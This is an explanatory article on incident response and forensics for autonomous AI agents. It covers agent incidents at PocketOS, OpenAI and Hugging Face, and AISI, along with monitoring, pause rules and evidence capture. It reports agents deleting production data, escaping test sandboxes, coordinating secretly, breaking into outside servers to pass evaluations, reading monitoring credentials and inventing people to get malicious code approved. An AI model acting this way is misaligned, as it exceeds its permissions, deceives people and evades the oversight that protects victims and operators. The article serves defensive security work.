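# Incident response and forensics when an autonomous AI agent causes damage

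## Agents, incidents and the ordinary incident response cycle

Incident response is the organised work of noticing damage to computer systems, stopping it, repairing it and finding out why it happened. Digital forensics is the part of that work that gathers and interprets evidence. Both developed to deal with human intruders and ordinary software, and companies now have to apply them to AI agents. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, and it takes many steps towards a task without a person approving each one.

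On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to its founder, Jeremy Crane, a single request to the cloud provider deleted both, and the outage lasted 30 hours (Computing, *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*). The agent was doing a job for the company at the time, and nobody had broken in.

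### The parts of an agent

The agent at PocketOS was Cursor, a coding product, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone who investigates such a case has to distinguish the product from the model. The model only takes in and writes text, so it cannot delete anything itself. The software around it, called the scaffold, turns its text into actions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the scaffold as the code that builds the model's input, puts its output into usable form and stands between the model and its tools. Those tools might be a browser, a command line, a database or a bank account. To use most of them, the agent also needs credentials, meaning passwords, keys or access tokens, and the system at the other end usually identifies the caller only by the credential. Many agents also have a memory, which consists of notes or records that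 the scaffold saves in one run and loads in the next.

At each step of the agent's loop, the scaffold assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the earlier steps, the results of earlier actions, and any documents the agent has fetched. The model then writes a continuation, usually some reasoning (the chain of thought) followed by a tool call, which is a single request to read or change something outside the model. The scaffold checks that the call is well formed, may compare it with a list of permitted actions or ask a person to approve it, and then runs it with the credentials the scaffold holds. The scaffold adds the result to the context, and the next step begins. The run ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a call, or when the run reaches a limit on time, steps or money.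 The stored record of the inputs, reasoning, calls and results, if someone has arranged to keep one, is called the transcript.

Harm can start in any of these parts. Ezell and colleagues give the examples of a programming agent that fails to fix a bug because its scaffold never shows it all the error messages, and a customer service agent that falls back on generic advice whenever the order database rejects its requests. Examining the model alone would not find the fault in either case. The parts also tend to belong to different companies. At PocketOS, the model was Anthropic's, the scaffold was Cursor's, the storage belonged to the cloud provider Railway, and only the data was the startup's own, so none of the four companies held all the records.

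### What counts as an incident

The usual starting point is a pair of definitions that Perset and Aranda (2024) drafted for the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Perset and Aranda explicitly mention interactions between agentic systems. They also count financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property. Without that clarification, it would be unclear where many agent accidents fit. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*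 (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, classifies the PocketOS case as an incident on this ground. The monitor's entries are machine-written and do not represent the OECD's official view.

Ezell and colleagues narrow the term "incident" to an event involving the use of an agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. Their definition does not require an attacker, and "agent incident" is used just as broadly below.

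Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. Perset and Aranda's OECD scheme classes a near miss as a hazard, while *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes both harm events and near misses in its working definition of an incident, noting that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. If an agent tries to delete a live database and a permission check blocks it, the event is a hazard under the OECD scheme and an incident under the broader definition. Under either definition, the transcript would look nearly the same as one from a successful deletion, and the cause would probably be the same too. A team that investigates only after actual harm therefore misses evidence it could have collected without any damage.

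Most people who respond to such events work in security teams, which use an older definition. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from a 2014 US statute. Under that definition, a cybersecurity incident is an occurrence that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority", or that violates or threatens to violate law, security policy or acceptable use rules. All seven of the paper's examples involve an attacker. The PocketOS deletion fits the first half of the definition poorly, because the company itself had set the agent to work. It may fit the second half, but only if the company had written a policy that the deletion broke.

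### The response cycle and its forensic side

Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, by Nelson and colleagues, is the current incident response guide from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its 2012 predecessor described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, which fed back into preparation. Responders still use these terms. Containment stops an incident from spreading or continuing. Eradication removes what caused it or would let it resume, such as malware or a breached account. Recovery returns systems to normal operation. Afterward, responders review what should change.

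Nelson and colleagues revised the circular model because incidents had changed. In 2012, they write, incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a team usually dealt with one in a day or two. Now incidents are frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so the work no longer fits a separate team that is active only during an incident. Revision 3 therefore spreads incident response across the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover continuous preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. An improvement category sits between these two layers and takes in lessons from every function as soon as somebody learns them. Nelson and colleagues also dropped most of the instructions for carrying out each step, arguing that techniques change too often for one static publication. They let organisations use whichever model of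 the cycle suits them, and prepare, detect, contain, eradicate, recover and review is still a fair summary of the work.

Forensics runs alongside the incident response cycle. NIST Special Publication 800-86 (2006) divides it into collecting data, examining the data for relevant items, analysing them and reporting the result. The most important rule in the first minutes is to collect the data that will disappear soonest. It comes from *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), an internet standards document better known as RFC 3227. Its "order of volatility" starts with the processor's registers and cache, followed by memory and the table of running processes, temporary files, the disk, and logs on other machines. An investigator who cuts the power loses the data at the top of the list. Closing an agent's session can likewise destroy its context if nobody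 has stored it.

Evidence has to be trustworthy as well as complete. Nelson and colleagues accept that teams will not keep a formal chain of custody (a record of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it) for every incident, since most malware cases never lead to a prosecution. They still treat the collected data as evidence and want its integrity and origin preserved.

### Four assumptions that agents break

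Response plans are designed to find an intruder or a faulty program. RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, says that existing plans assume a human adversary. The NIST text supports this claim, since Nelson and colleagues recommend that responders characterise the threat actor, enrich their logs with intelligence about known attackers, and check decoy systems for traces of the attacker's behaviour. None of this would have helped at PocketOS. Treating the incident as a software defect to be patched is not much better, because the agent may have chosen a harmful action while every component worked as built. The cause could be text planted in a document the agent read (prompt injection), an aim it learned wrongly in training, or a misleading tool, and each needs a different repair.

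*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a presentation from the technology investor In-Q-Tel, cites a 2021 study of 169 AI incidents reported in the media, 95% of which were unintentional. The incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before today's agents existed, and include only those that journalists chose to cover, so the percentage is weak evidence about agents in 2026. It does suggest that attacks have long made up a smaller share of AI failures than of the incidents security teams train for.

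Security monitoring relies heavily on identity, so a login from a strange place raises an alarm, while a valid key used within its permissions mostly does not. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Crane complained that broadly permitted tokens let the agent reach across environments, and that the provider's interface let one call wipe both data and backups without confirmation. Checks on the token and its permissions would both have passed, but it was wrong to infer from them that somebody at PocketOS wanted the volume deleted. That inference is usually safe with human staff, because a person with the key also knows roughly what the company wants. With an agent, it needs separate evidence, such as the task the user gave.

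Stolen credentials are easier in this respect, because the owner can at least say that the use was unauthorised. SANS, a security training company, has described a July 2026 intrusion in which an autonomous agent took service account tokens from an AI company. The defenders saw this as an old problem at a new scale.

In the same incident, the attacking agent issued about 20,000 commands, by the affected company's approximate count, but the defenders still had time to react. SANS describes three days of quiet automated probing before the full attack on the fourth day. Alerts fired over a weekend, but the alerting rules gave them too low a severity to page anyone, so the time was lost. In the PocketOS incident, a single call did the damage and the whole event took nine seconds. No on-call rota is fast enough for that, so the outcome depends on safeguards already in place, such as a confirmation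 step, a narrower token or a backup kept somewhere else. Speed therefore moves work from response to preparation in some cases, and in others it only makes a slow response more damaging. SANS takes the second view of its own case, which it sums up as the standard playbook run faster, with a short list of new capabilities. SANS has an interest in that conclusion because it sells courses in the playbook, but the defending team mostly agreed when asked the same question.

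The last assumption is that the same input gives the same behaviour. In a traditional incident, according to Microsoft's security blog, responders replay what happened, trace the code path, patch the defect and confirm that the bad result has gone. A language model normally draws each next word from a probability distribution, so two runs from an identical context can diverge after a sentence. An agent's behaviour can also vary because the web pages, files and databases it reads may have changed since the first run.

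This makes it harder to investigate the incident and to prove that a repair worked. If an investigator reruns the agent and it behaves well, that does not show that the original record is wrong. If engineers change the system prompt and the harm does not recur, that may be luck. If a harmful act occurs in one run out of a hundred, there is about a 37% chance that 100 test runs would all be clean with no repair at all (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times), and it takes around 300 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. Microsoft therefore recommends watch periods after each stage of a fix, with testing under varied conditions, whereas a conventional patch might need a single pass.

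### What the published frameworks change

The main published adaptations keep the cycle but change what each phase includes. The fullest is the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group under the standards consortium OASIS Open. The coalition maps its advice onto NIST's Revision 3. OASIS Open announced the framework on 18 November 2025 in *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). Microsoft's advice is shorter and comes from its own response practice.

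| Phase | Ordinary practice in NIST's guide | What changes for AI systems and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Policies, roles, playbooks | Coalition for Secure AI: inventories of models, datasets and prompts; a version history for system prompts; tracking of tool use |
| Detect | Monitoring of logins, networks, software and logs | Coalition for Secure AI: logs of each agent step, with tool calls and retries. Microsoft: odd output patterns, spikes in user reports |
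| Contain | Isolating machines, quarantining malware, halting infected containers | Coalition for Secure AI: disabling the agent's tools, tightening authorisation, resetting memory. Microsoft: filters and restricted access within the first hour |
| Eradicate | Deleting malware, disabling breached accounts, closing vulnerabilities | Coalition for Secure AI: removing poisoned data, rolling back the model, rewriting the system prompt, then trying to reproduce the attack |
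| Recover | Clean backups, rebuilt systems, new passwords | Coalition for Secure AI: phased return with closer monitoring. Microsoft: watch periods |
| Review | Root causes, lessons passed on at once | Coalition for Secure AI: a review within one to two weeks; findings feed later training. Microsoft: acceptance that no single defect may emerge |

The containment row is the most useful to someone with a misbehaving agent. Taking away the agent's tools stops it from acting while keeping the model, context and memory available for study, which disconnecting a whole server might not do. But two pieces of advice in that row conflict. The coalition recommends making forensic copies before containment, while Microsoft recommends containing first and investigating in parallel. A team can do both during a slow data leak, but if an agent is deleting records, copying first means losing more of them.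 The coalition's own list has a similar conflict, since it includes resetting an agent's memory and purging its conversation history as containment steps, and both would destroy evidence unless a copy already exists. The coalition warns responders not to destroy evidence during containment but doesn't explain how to avoid it.

The coalition rightly says that investigators need a model's raw outputs, along with the prompts and settings that produced them, because the model will generally not give exactly the same output twice. Since storage is finite, the coalition advises organisations to decide at the design stage what they will keep. Microsoft adds that AI products often ship with minimal logging and short retention to protect users' privacy, which leaves investigators with less evidence than security teams may expect. Organisations have to decide before an incident how to balance privacy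 against forensic needs.

All of this advice would help with an incident like the one at PocketOS, but very little of it is about that kind of incident. The coalition aims to limit the impact of "AI system exploitation", and its table of incident types has a single row for "Rogue Agentic AI", with the example of an agent that closes a curtain when a user says thanks. The six playbooks in its sample library cover poisoned training data, prompt injection, two kinds of memory tampering, poisoned retrieval documents and the theft of cloud credentials. At triage, the coalition tells responders to classify the event by "AI attack categories", where a responder with a deleted database and no attacker would find only the curtain example to go by.

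OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025), from a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities, comes closer in its definitions to covering incidents without an attacker. OWASP prefers the OECD wording and notes that unpredictable output can cause harm with no attacker present. Its opening cases include Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy that led a tribunal to rule against the airline. OWASP also asks how to contain an incident in which the AI system itself is the source of harmful actions. The guide's chapters on preparation, severity and reporting apply whatever the cause, but all three chapters of event-specific guidance have titles that begin "Attacks on".

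Microsoft's advice covers systems that behave in ways their users did not expect, whether or not an attacker is involved. Its examples are mostly of harmful content, which a filter can block, but a content filter does little to stop a destructive command. Ezell and colleagues include both agents that were attacked and agents that were not in one framework, but it is for analysing causes after an incident and does not cover how to stop the agent.

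The US government's definitions set a sharper boundary. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation of 14 May 2026, quote the definition from the AI incident playbook of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership run by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. It covers dangers to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems that the AI system enables or creates, or of information stored on any of them, again "without lawful authority". Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, shown at the same NIST workshop, explains that the shared working definition includes cases where an AI system is the victim but excludes those where it helps an attacker deceive people, for instance by making phishing more convincing. Nelson also lists autonomously executing an attack campaign as a role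 for AI, but does not say whether the definition covers it, and asks what guidance would suit incidents in which only the attacker uses AI.

Raunak and Cihon propose to close the gap by adding a category for "AI-induced incidents" alongside attacks on AI. In these incidents, harm comes from the use or failure of a system whose security nobody has compromised. Their examples of malfunction include hallucination, operational failures in high-stakes settings, and reward hacking, in which a system achieves its literal goal in an unwanted way. NIST planned a separate workstream for each category, and the workshop included a panel on roles and responsibilities in the era of agents.

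Two other NIST projects bear on agent security. A request for information on securing agents drew over 80 substantive comments in March 2026 (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026, *Securing AI Agent Systems*). A draft profile that applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI drew more than 1,400 comments, from which NIST (2026) concluded that organisations wanted practical guidance built on their existing security practices. For agents that have not been attacked, the second workstream is the relevant one. Raunak and Cihon gave it a particular focus on national security and public safety, so a car rental software company that loses its customers' reservations for a day would be a marginal case at best.

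## Noticing an agent incident and deciding to act on it

Responders can't contain an incident until someone sees a sign of trouble and decides to interrupt the agent. Deciding can be harder than noticing. In the most thoroughly documented agent incident so far, staff at OpenAI saw the first signs in late May 2026 but let the work continue until 19 July, apart from a short break early that month.

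The agents were taking an internal test of hacking skill. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, they escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them pass. They combined previously unknown software flaws with credentials that other people had left exposed online, and shared what they learned on a message board they improvised on one of OpenAI's servers. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident during a similar test.

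### Where the first signal comes from

Network monitoring tracks which machines connect to which and how much data they send. On 28 July it alerted AISI to data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, which hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used the anonymity network to get round restrictions on GitHub, the public site where programmers share code, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so ordinary web traffic to GitHub would have looked normal even while carrying a malicious code change, and might not have triggered an alert.

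Identity monitoring tracks accounts, keys and permissions, but as at PocketOS, a valid credential used within its permissions looks legitimate. OpenAI had given its agents a shared credential to download software from an internal package server. The agents used it to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw, so there was no break-in to detect. Because many agents shared the credential, a log of its use would not by itself have shown which agent wrote what.

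Agents can also gain access to monitoring tools. On 19 July OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included sensor credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials, but an intruder holding such credentials might be able to blind the tool. This is a reason to keep at least one source of alerts outside the systems an agent could reach.

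A service outage is hard to miss, but it comes late. OpenAI's package server failed on 4 July, eight days after agents had gained administrator control of it. It failed because the agents were using it so heavily, and lighter use would have caused no outage. People who respond to an outage also tend to focus on restoring the service, and may stop investigating once it is running.

Some companies now have a second AI model read an agent's chain of thought and tool calls and flag anything suspicious. Of these signals, only this one can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, quotes one agent's reasoning, in which the agent remarked that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then reminded itself of the goal. Such a monitor misses whatever the model does not write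 down. OpenAI ran these monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations in this incident. Hugging Face could not have used one, because a victim normally has no access to the attacking agent's reasoning.

People outside the operating organisation sometimes notice an incident first. In the AISI case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer spotted the problem and rejected the code. The maintainer could judge the code's content, which network monitoring could not, but could not tell from the fake identities who was running the agent. Reports from users are also limited, because a car rental customer can report a missing booking only after the database is gone.

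Victims often know the least about the source of an incident, even though they know the most about the harm. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a language model sorted the company's security alerts and the correlation between several of them exposed the intrusion. By 16 July the company knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not which model powered the agents or who was running them.

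### Who knew what at OpenAI

The message board began on 12 May, when an agent stuck on a training task left a note asking others for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had used the package server to reach the internet. OpenAI says that around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not named the team or said whom the team told.

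On 27 June a security tool flagged a port sweep, a scan that checks which network services on a set of machines respond. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They also found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Agents had obtained administrator rights on the server the previous evening, but responders did not discover this for another week.

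Responders discovered the incident because of a server outage. On 5 July, while restoring the server, they found an unauthorised permanent account and add-ons that let the agents run commands. They took the server offline, kept its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. A rebuilt server was running about five and a half hours after they opened the security incident. The leaders responsible for detection and response still did not understand that the agents had been communicating, or why that mattered.

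The published accounts differ slightly on what happened to the messages. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), reconstructed from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, lists deleting them among the steps OpenAI took. OpenAI's later summary describes the loss of the board as a side effect of the rebuild. The difference matters because anyone who deliberately deleted the messages would have known they existed.

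Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, so the repair lasted no more than a day, and they had a new message board by that afternoon. On the night of 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to get out, but the agent found another way. OpenAI describes no alert from this block, which came little more than a day before agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production systems.

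The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July without anyone at OpenAI noticing. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists among the main findings that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' role until a week after the breach.

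The alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned unusual identity-related requests tied to the package server. It was unrelated to the earlier Hugging Face intrusion. By then, agents were separately attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents read the stored secrets, took over a host machine and created an administrator account.

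On 20 July, with the clean-up under way, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside storage account. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an attack against it, and that its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's server and the same storage account. Neither company could easily have linked the agents to the attack alone, because OpenAI had the agents and Hugging Face had the evidence of harm. OpenAI announced its involvement the following day.

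### A quicker response at AISI

AISI's incident also happened during a hacking test, which allowed internet access and ran with the model developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI ran the test 122 times across seven models. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond what the test permitted, and investigators counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

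The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes of the network alert on the morning of 28 July and found the malicious code proposal. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models. Every run had ended within an hour of the alert.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| First known activity | 12 May (message board); 11 July (Hugging Face's production systems) | 25 July |
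| Earlier signs that staff had seen | Late May, 27 June, 5 July | None reported |
| Alert that led to the stop | 19 July, unusual identity-related requests | 28 July, unusual outbound data |
| From that alert to action | Over five and a half hours before runs began to stop | All runs ended within an hour |

AISI's one-hour response is impressive, but the agents had already been acting out of bounds for about three days. AISI attributes the delay to its general security monitoring, which picked up the traffic after the fact and was not designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. For a victim, the delay starts at the first harmful act, and counted from then, both organisations were days late.

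Spot checks would not have been a reliable substitute. A reviewer who read ten of AISI's 122 transcripts at random would have had about a 41% chance of missing all ten problem runs. A person, or more realistically another model, has to look at every run.

### Why the early signs looked like infrastructure faults

OpenAI has not published why its staff let the run continue on 27 June. They had correctly identified the evaluation, the message board and the use of the server as a route into the network. One likely explanation is that a test of hacking skill is supposed to produce hacking, so the port sweep seemed innocent once they had traced it to ExploitGym. Responders under time pressure can easily assume that an agent is staying inside its test because they know which test it is taking, but knowing the test does not establish that.

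The 5 July investigation had a different problem. It began with a broken server, and the responders could describe everything they found as damage to that server: a bad account, bad add-ons, and a flaw to report to the vendor. OpenAI treated it as a security incident, and the repairs were sensible for the case as the responders understood it, but none of them addressed the agents' inclination to look for a way out. OpenAI notes that the agents behind the July message board had been in training while the earlier board and internet access existed. When they returned to the patched server, they still had the habits they had learned before the repairs.

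Nobody seems to have connected the May observation, the June alert and the July outage. One team had the observation, the on-call staff had the alert, and the leaders handling the outage understood neither. OpenAI says that agent behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it may take people from several specialist teams. An engineer who sees agents leaving notes for each other may have no form to fill in and no obvious person to call. The timing may also have contributed, since 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, but OpenAI does not say whether staffing was a factor.

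*Incident 1604* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, includes a New York Times report that two employees had also given top executives a broader warning about security months earlier, and that the executives had ignored them. A responder couldn't use such a warning to decide which run to stop, but it makes it harder to blame the missed signals solely on whoever was on call.

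OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in its summary of the same date it wrote that they "should have". The summary's wording is more candid, and the timeline supports it.

### Triggers, deadlines and the right to stop a run

OpenAI has since changed both its monitoring and the rules for acting on it. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The monitors feed a notification system meant to alert security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the people paged are allowed to end the experiment themselves.

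The most important change is that OpenAI now expects the paged teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

Two other parts of the plan were still under development when OpenAI published it. Severity triggers will define which behaviour staff must escalate and what response each level requires. OpenAI's examples of such behaviour are attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs, and bypassing another company's security controls. OpenAI also intends to decide who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, order containment, coordinate warnings to affected parties and approve a restart.

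These rules would probably have made a difference in the summer's events. The May sighting was clearly unauthorised coordination between agents, and the planned protocol covers employee reports as well as automated alerts. On 27 June the responders had confirmed the activity, so they could hardly have shown that the alert was false. The 7 July restart would have needed approval from someone with the authority to refuse it. On 19 July, an immediate page at 12:03 would have led to a pause by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

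The rule's weak point is the term "false positive". The June alert was accurate, but staff apparently considered the behaviour it showed tolerable. A responder who thinks hacking is normal in a hacking test could call the same alert a false positive under the new rule and carry on. OpenAI could fix this by stating that an accurate alert is not a false positive, even if the behaviour looks expected. A 30-minute limit also wouldn't help with an incident like the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

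### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI says that if its current chain-of-thought monitor had been running, it would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The company said this after the investigation, when it already understood the incident in detail.

The monitor could have missed the agents' first two days back on the internet and still have met the one-day mark in OpenAI's statement. The agents got back online just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. On the morning of 9 July, some 44 hours before that breach, they broke into an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal. A page 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach would fit OpenAI's statement but would have come too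 late for that customer.

While reviewing old training and evaluation records, OpenAI also used what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitor's recall (the share of real cases it flags) for the kinds of behaviour involved. OpenAI does not say whether the deployed monitor received the same improvement. If it did, its success on the July transcripts is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar incident, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one. The company has also published no false alarm rate for the monitor. Without one, readers cannot tell how well the monitor separates incidents from ordinary runs, since a monitor that flagged every run would also have caught the July activity.

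There are still good reasons to think a monitor would have helped. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and some refused to join in because they recognised it as hacking of real infrastructure. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran auto-review, an existing product feature in which a second model checks tool calls that need extra permissions, over a set of transcripts from the incident. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. That evidence is somewhat stronger, because OpenAI does not describe adapting the feature to the incident. A better test of the monitor would be to run the version that existed before July, unchanged, over all the evaluations from that month and publish how many harmless and harmful runs it flagged.

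Even a perfect monitor can only alert responders. OpenAI's responders received an accurate alert in June and chose not to act, so detection is much more useful if responders follow the pause rule.

### The cost of false alarms

A rule that stops work whenever staff are in doubt will stop a lot of harmless work. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related security alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and that only 5.8% were genuine risks. These are general security alerts, and a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning might produce a larger or smaller share of false alarms. Hacking evaluations are particularly hard to monitor because an attack on the assigned target and an attack on the surrounding environment can involve much the same reasoning and commands.

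By a rough calculation, even if only 5.8% of alerts are genuine, pausing on every alert is worthwhile when an unstopped incident would do more than about 17 times as much harm as a pause (1 divided by 0.058), assuming the pause prevents that harm. Pausing an internal evaluation wastes some computing time and delays the work. The Hugging Face incident harmed Hugging Face and also led OpenAI to shut down a whole family of research models and keep its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold into late August. Pausing that evaluation would have been worthwhile even if a much smaller share of alerts were genuine. By contrast, stopping an agent that processes customers' orders may itself cause an outage, so its operator would reasonably want better evidence first.

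The calculation doesn't account for how repeated false alarms affect the people who answer them. At these rates, staff dismiss about 16 alerts for each real one, and they are likely to dismiss alerts faster over time. Companies can protect their staff by paging them only for the highest severities, but then a real alert ranked too low won't page anyone. That happened in the July intrusion that SANS described, and SANS's description closely matches Hugging Face's account. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day, which helps only if the system ranks the signal correctly.

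OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when paged staff do not respond, and eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. With no person checking for false alarms, the monitor's error rate would determine how often legitimate work is stopped.

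## What to capture before an agent is shut down

Shutting an agent down can destroy the best evidence of what it did, because the model retains nothing between calls and the scaffold may discard the context. Faster shutdowns increase this risk because they leave less time to save the evidence, and if OpenAI succeeds in ending severe cases automatically, nobody will have time to copy anything by hand first.

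### What disappears first

Brezinski and Killalea's order of volatility, in which investigators collect the shortest-lived data first, still works for agents. The processor's registers and cache matter less than they used to, and the agent's context replaces them at the top of the list. The lifetimes in the table are rough and vary a lot with how a company has set up its scaffold.

| What to capture | Where it lives | How fast it vanishes | Question it answers |
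|---|---|---|---|
| Current context, and any summary that replaced earlier text | The scaffold's working memory | Minutes; at once if the session closes | What text did the model have when it acted? |
| Running processes and temporary files | The machine or container where the agent's commands run | Seconds to hours; at once on a reset | What was the agent's code doing, and what had it prepared? |
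| Queued jobs and sub-agents | Schedulers, job queues, other sessions | Minutes to days, as jobs finish | What will carry on after the agent stops? |
| Tool results | The context, sometimes the tool's own logs | With the context; days to weeks in logs | Did the tool give the agent accurate information? |
| Retrieved pages as the agent saw them | The context; the original is on someone else's site | With the context; the original can change at any time | Did outside text divert the agent? |
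| Memory stores | Files or a database that the scaffold loads | When this run or a later one overwrites them | What did earlier runs pass on to this one? |
| Credentials and the identity used | The scaffold's settings; logs of the systems it called | Minutes to hours for short-lived tokens; weeks for logs | Which agent acted, and what could it reach? |
| System prompt, scaffold version, permissions | Code repository and settings | At the next update | What had people told the agent to do, and what had they allowed? |
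| Exact model version and sampling settings | Records of each request and response | Weeks to months, until the provider changes or retires something | Can an investigator rerun the same system? |

A model's context can hold only so much text, so when a long run nears the limit, many scaffolds have a model summarise the earlier steps and then continue from the summary. A responder who copies the context after that point gets only the summary, but investigators need the original text too. Suppose a user's first message said to leave the production database alone, the summary omitted this, and the agent then damaged the database. An investigator would need the original to learn that the instruction existed, and the summary to avoid concluding that the agent had ignored it.

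Sub-agents, which are agents that the first agent started, can keep running after it stops, and so can ordinary background programs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack by researchers from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. It describes agents that set up automatic processes to send information about the test's scoring to the message board after the agents had stopped running. A responder who assumed the evidence ended with the agent's session would have missed these processes.

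The scaffold has to save the text of retrieved pages as it reached the model, not just their addresses, because the company often has no control over the originals. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, points out that text planted on someone else's web page can divert an agent and then change or disappear before anyone investigates. A page can also show different content to an agent than to a human visitor.

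### Nine seconds of damage and a responder after five minutes

Suppose a coding agent takes one step every three seconds, and each step adds 1,500 tokens to its context (a token is a fragment of text, about four characters in English). The context already holds 60,000 tokens when the incident starts, and the scaffold will summarise it at 150,000. In the first nine seconds, the agent finds a credential, uses it and deletes a database in three steps. It then continues its task because it has received no instruction to stop.

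The agent adds the remaining 90,000 tokens in 60 steps, so the scaffold writes its summary after three minutes. When the responder arrives after five minutes, the agent has taken 100 steps. Three of those steps did the damage, and the live context has only a summary of them. If the agent had finished its task before then, the scaffold might have closed the session and deleted the container (the sealed-off environment where the agent's commands run), and the responder would find even less evidence.

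Copying this data at regular intervals would preserve some of it. Text accumulates in the context, so a copy made every minute would capture the three harmful steps before the summary replaced them. But processes start and exit, and a list of running processes made once a minute has only a 15% chance (9/60) of falling within a given nine-second window.

The reliable method is for the scaffold to record each step as it happens. Before running a tool call, it should write the model's full input, its output and the exact call to a separate system, then add the result afterwards. The order matters because a destructive call may also destroy the log. Sending the log in batches creates a similar risk. If the agent's machine sends its records every 30 seconds and fails just before a batch is due, the entire record of a nine-second incident could be lost.

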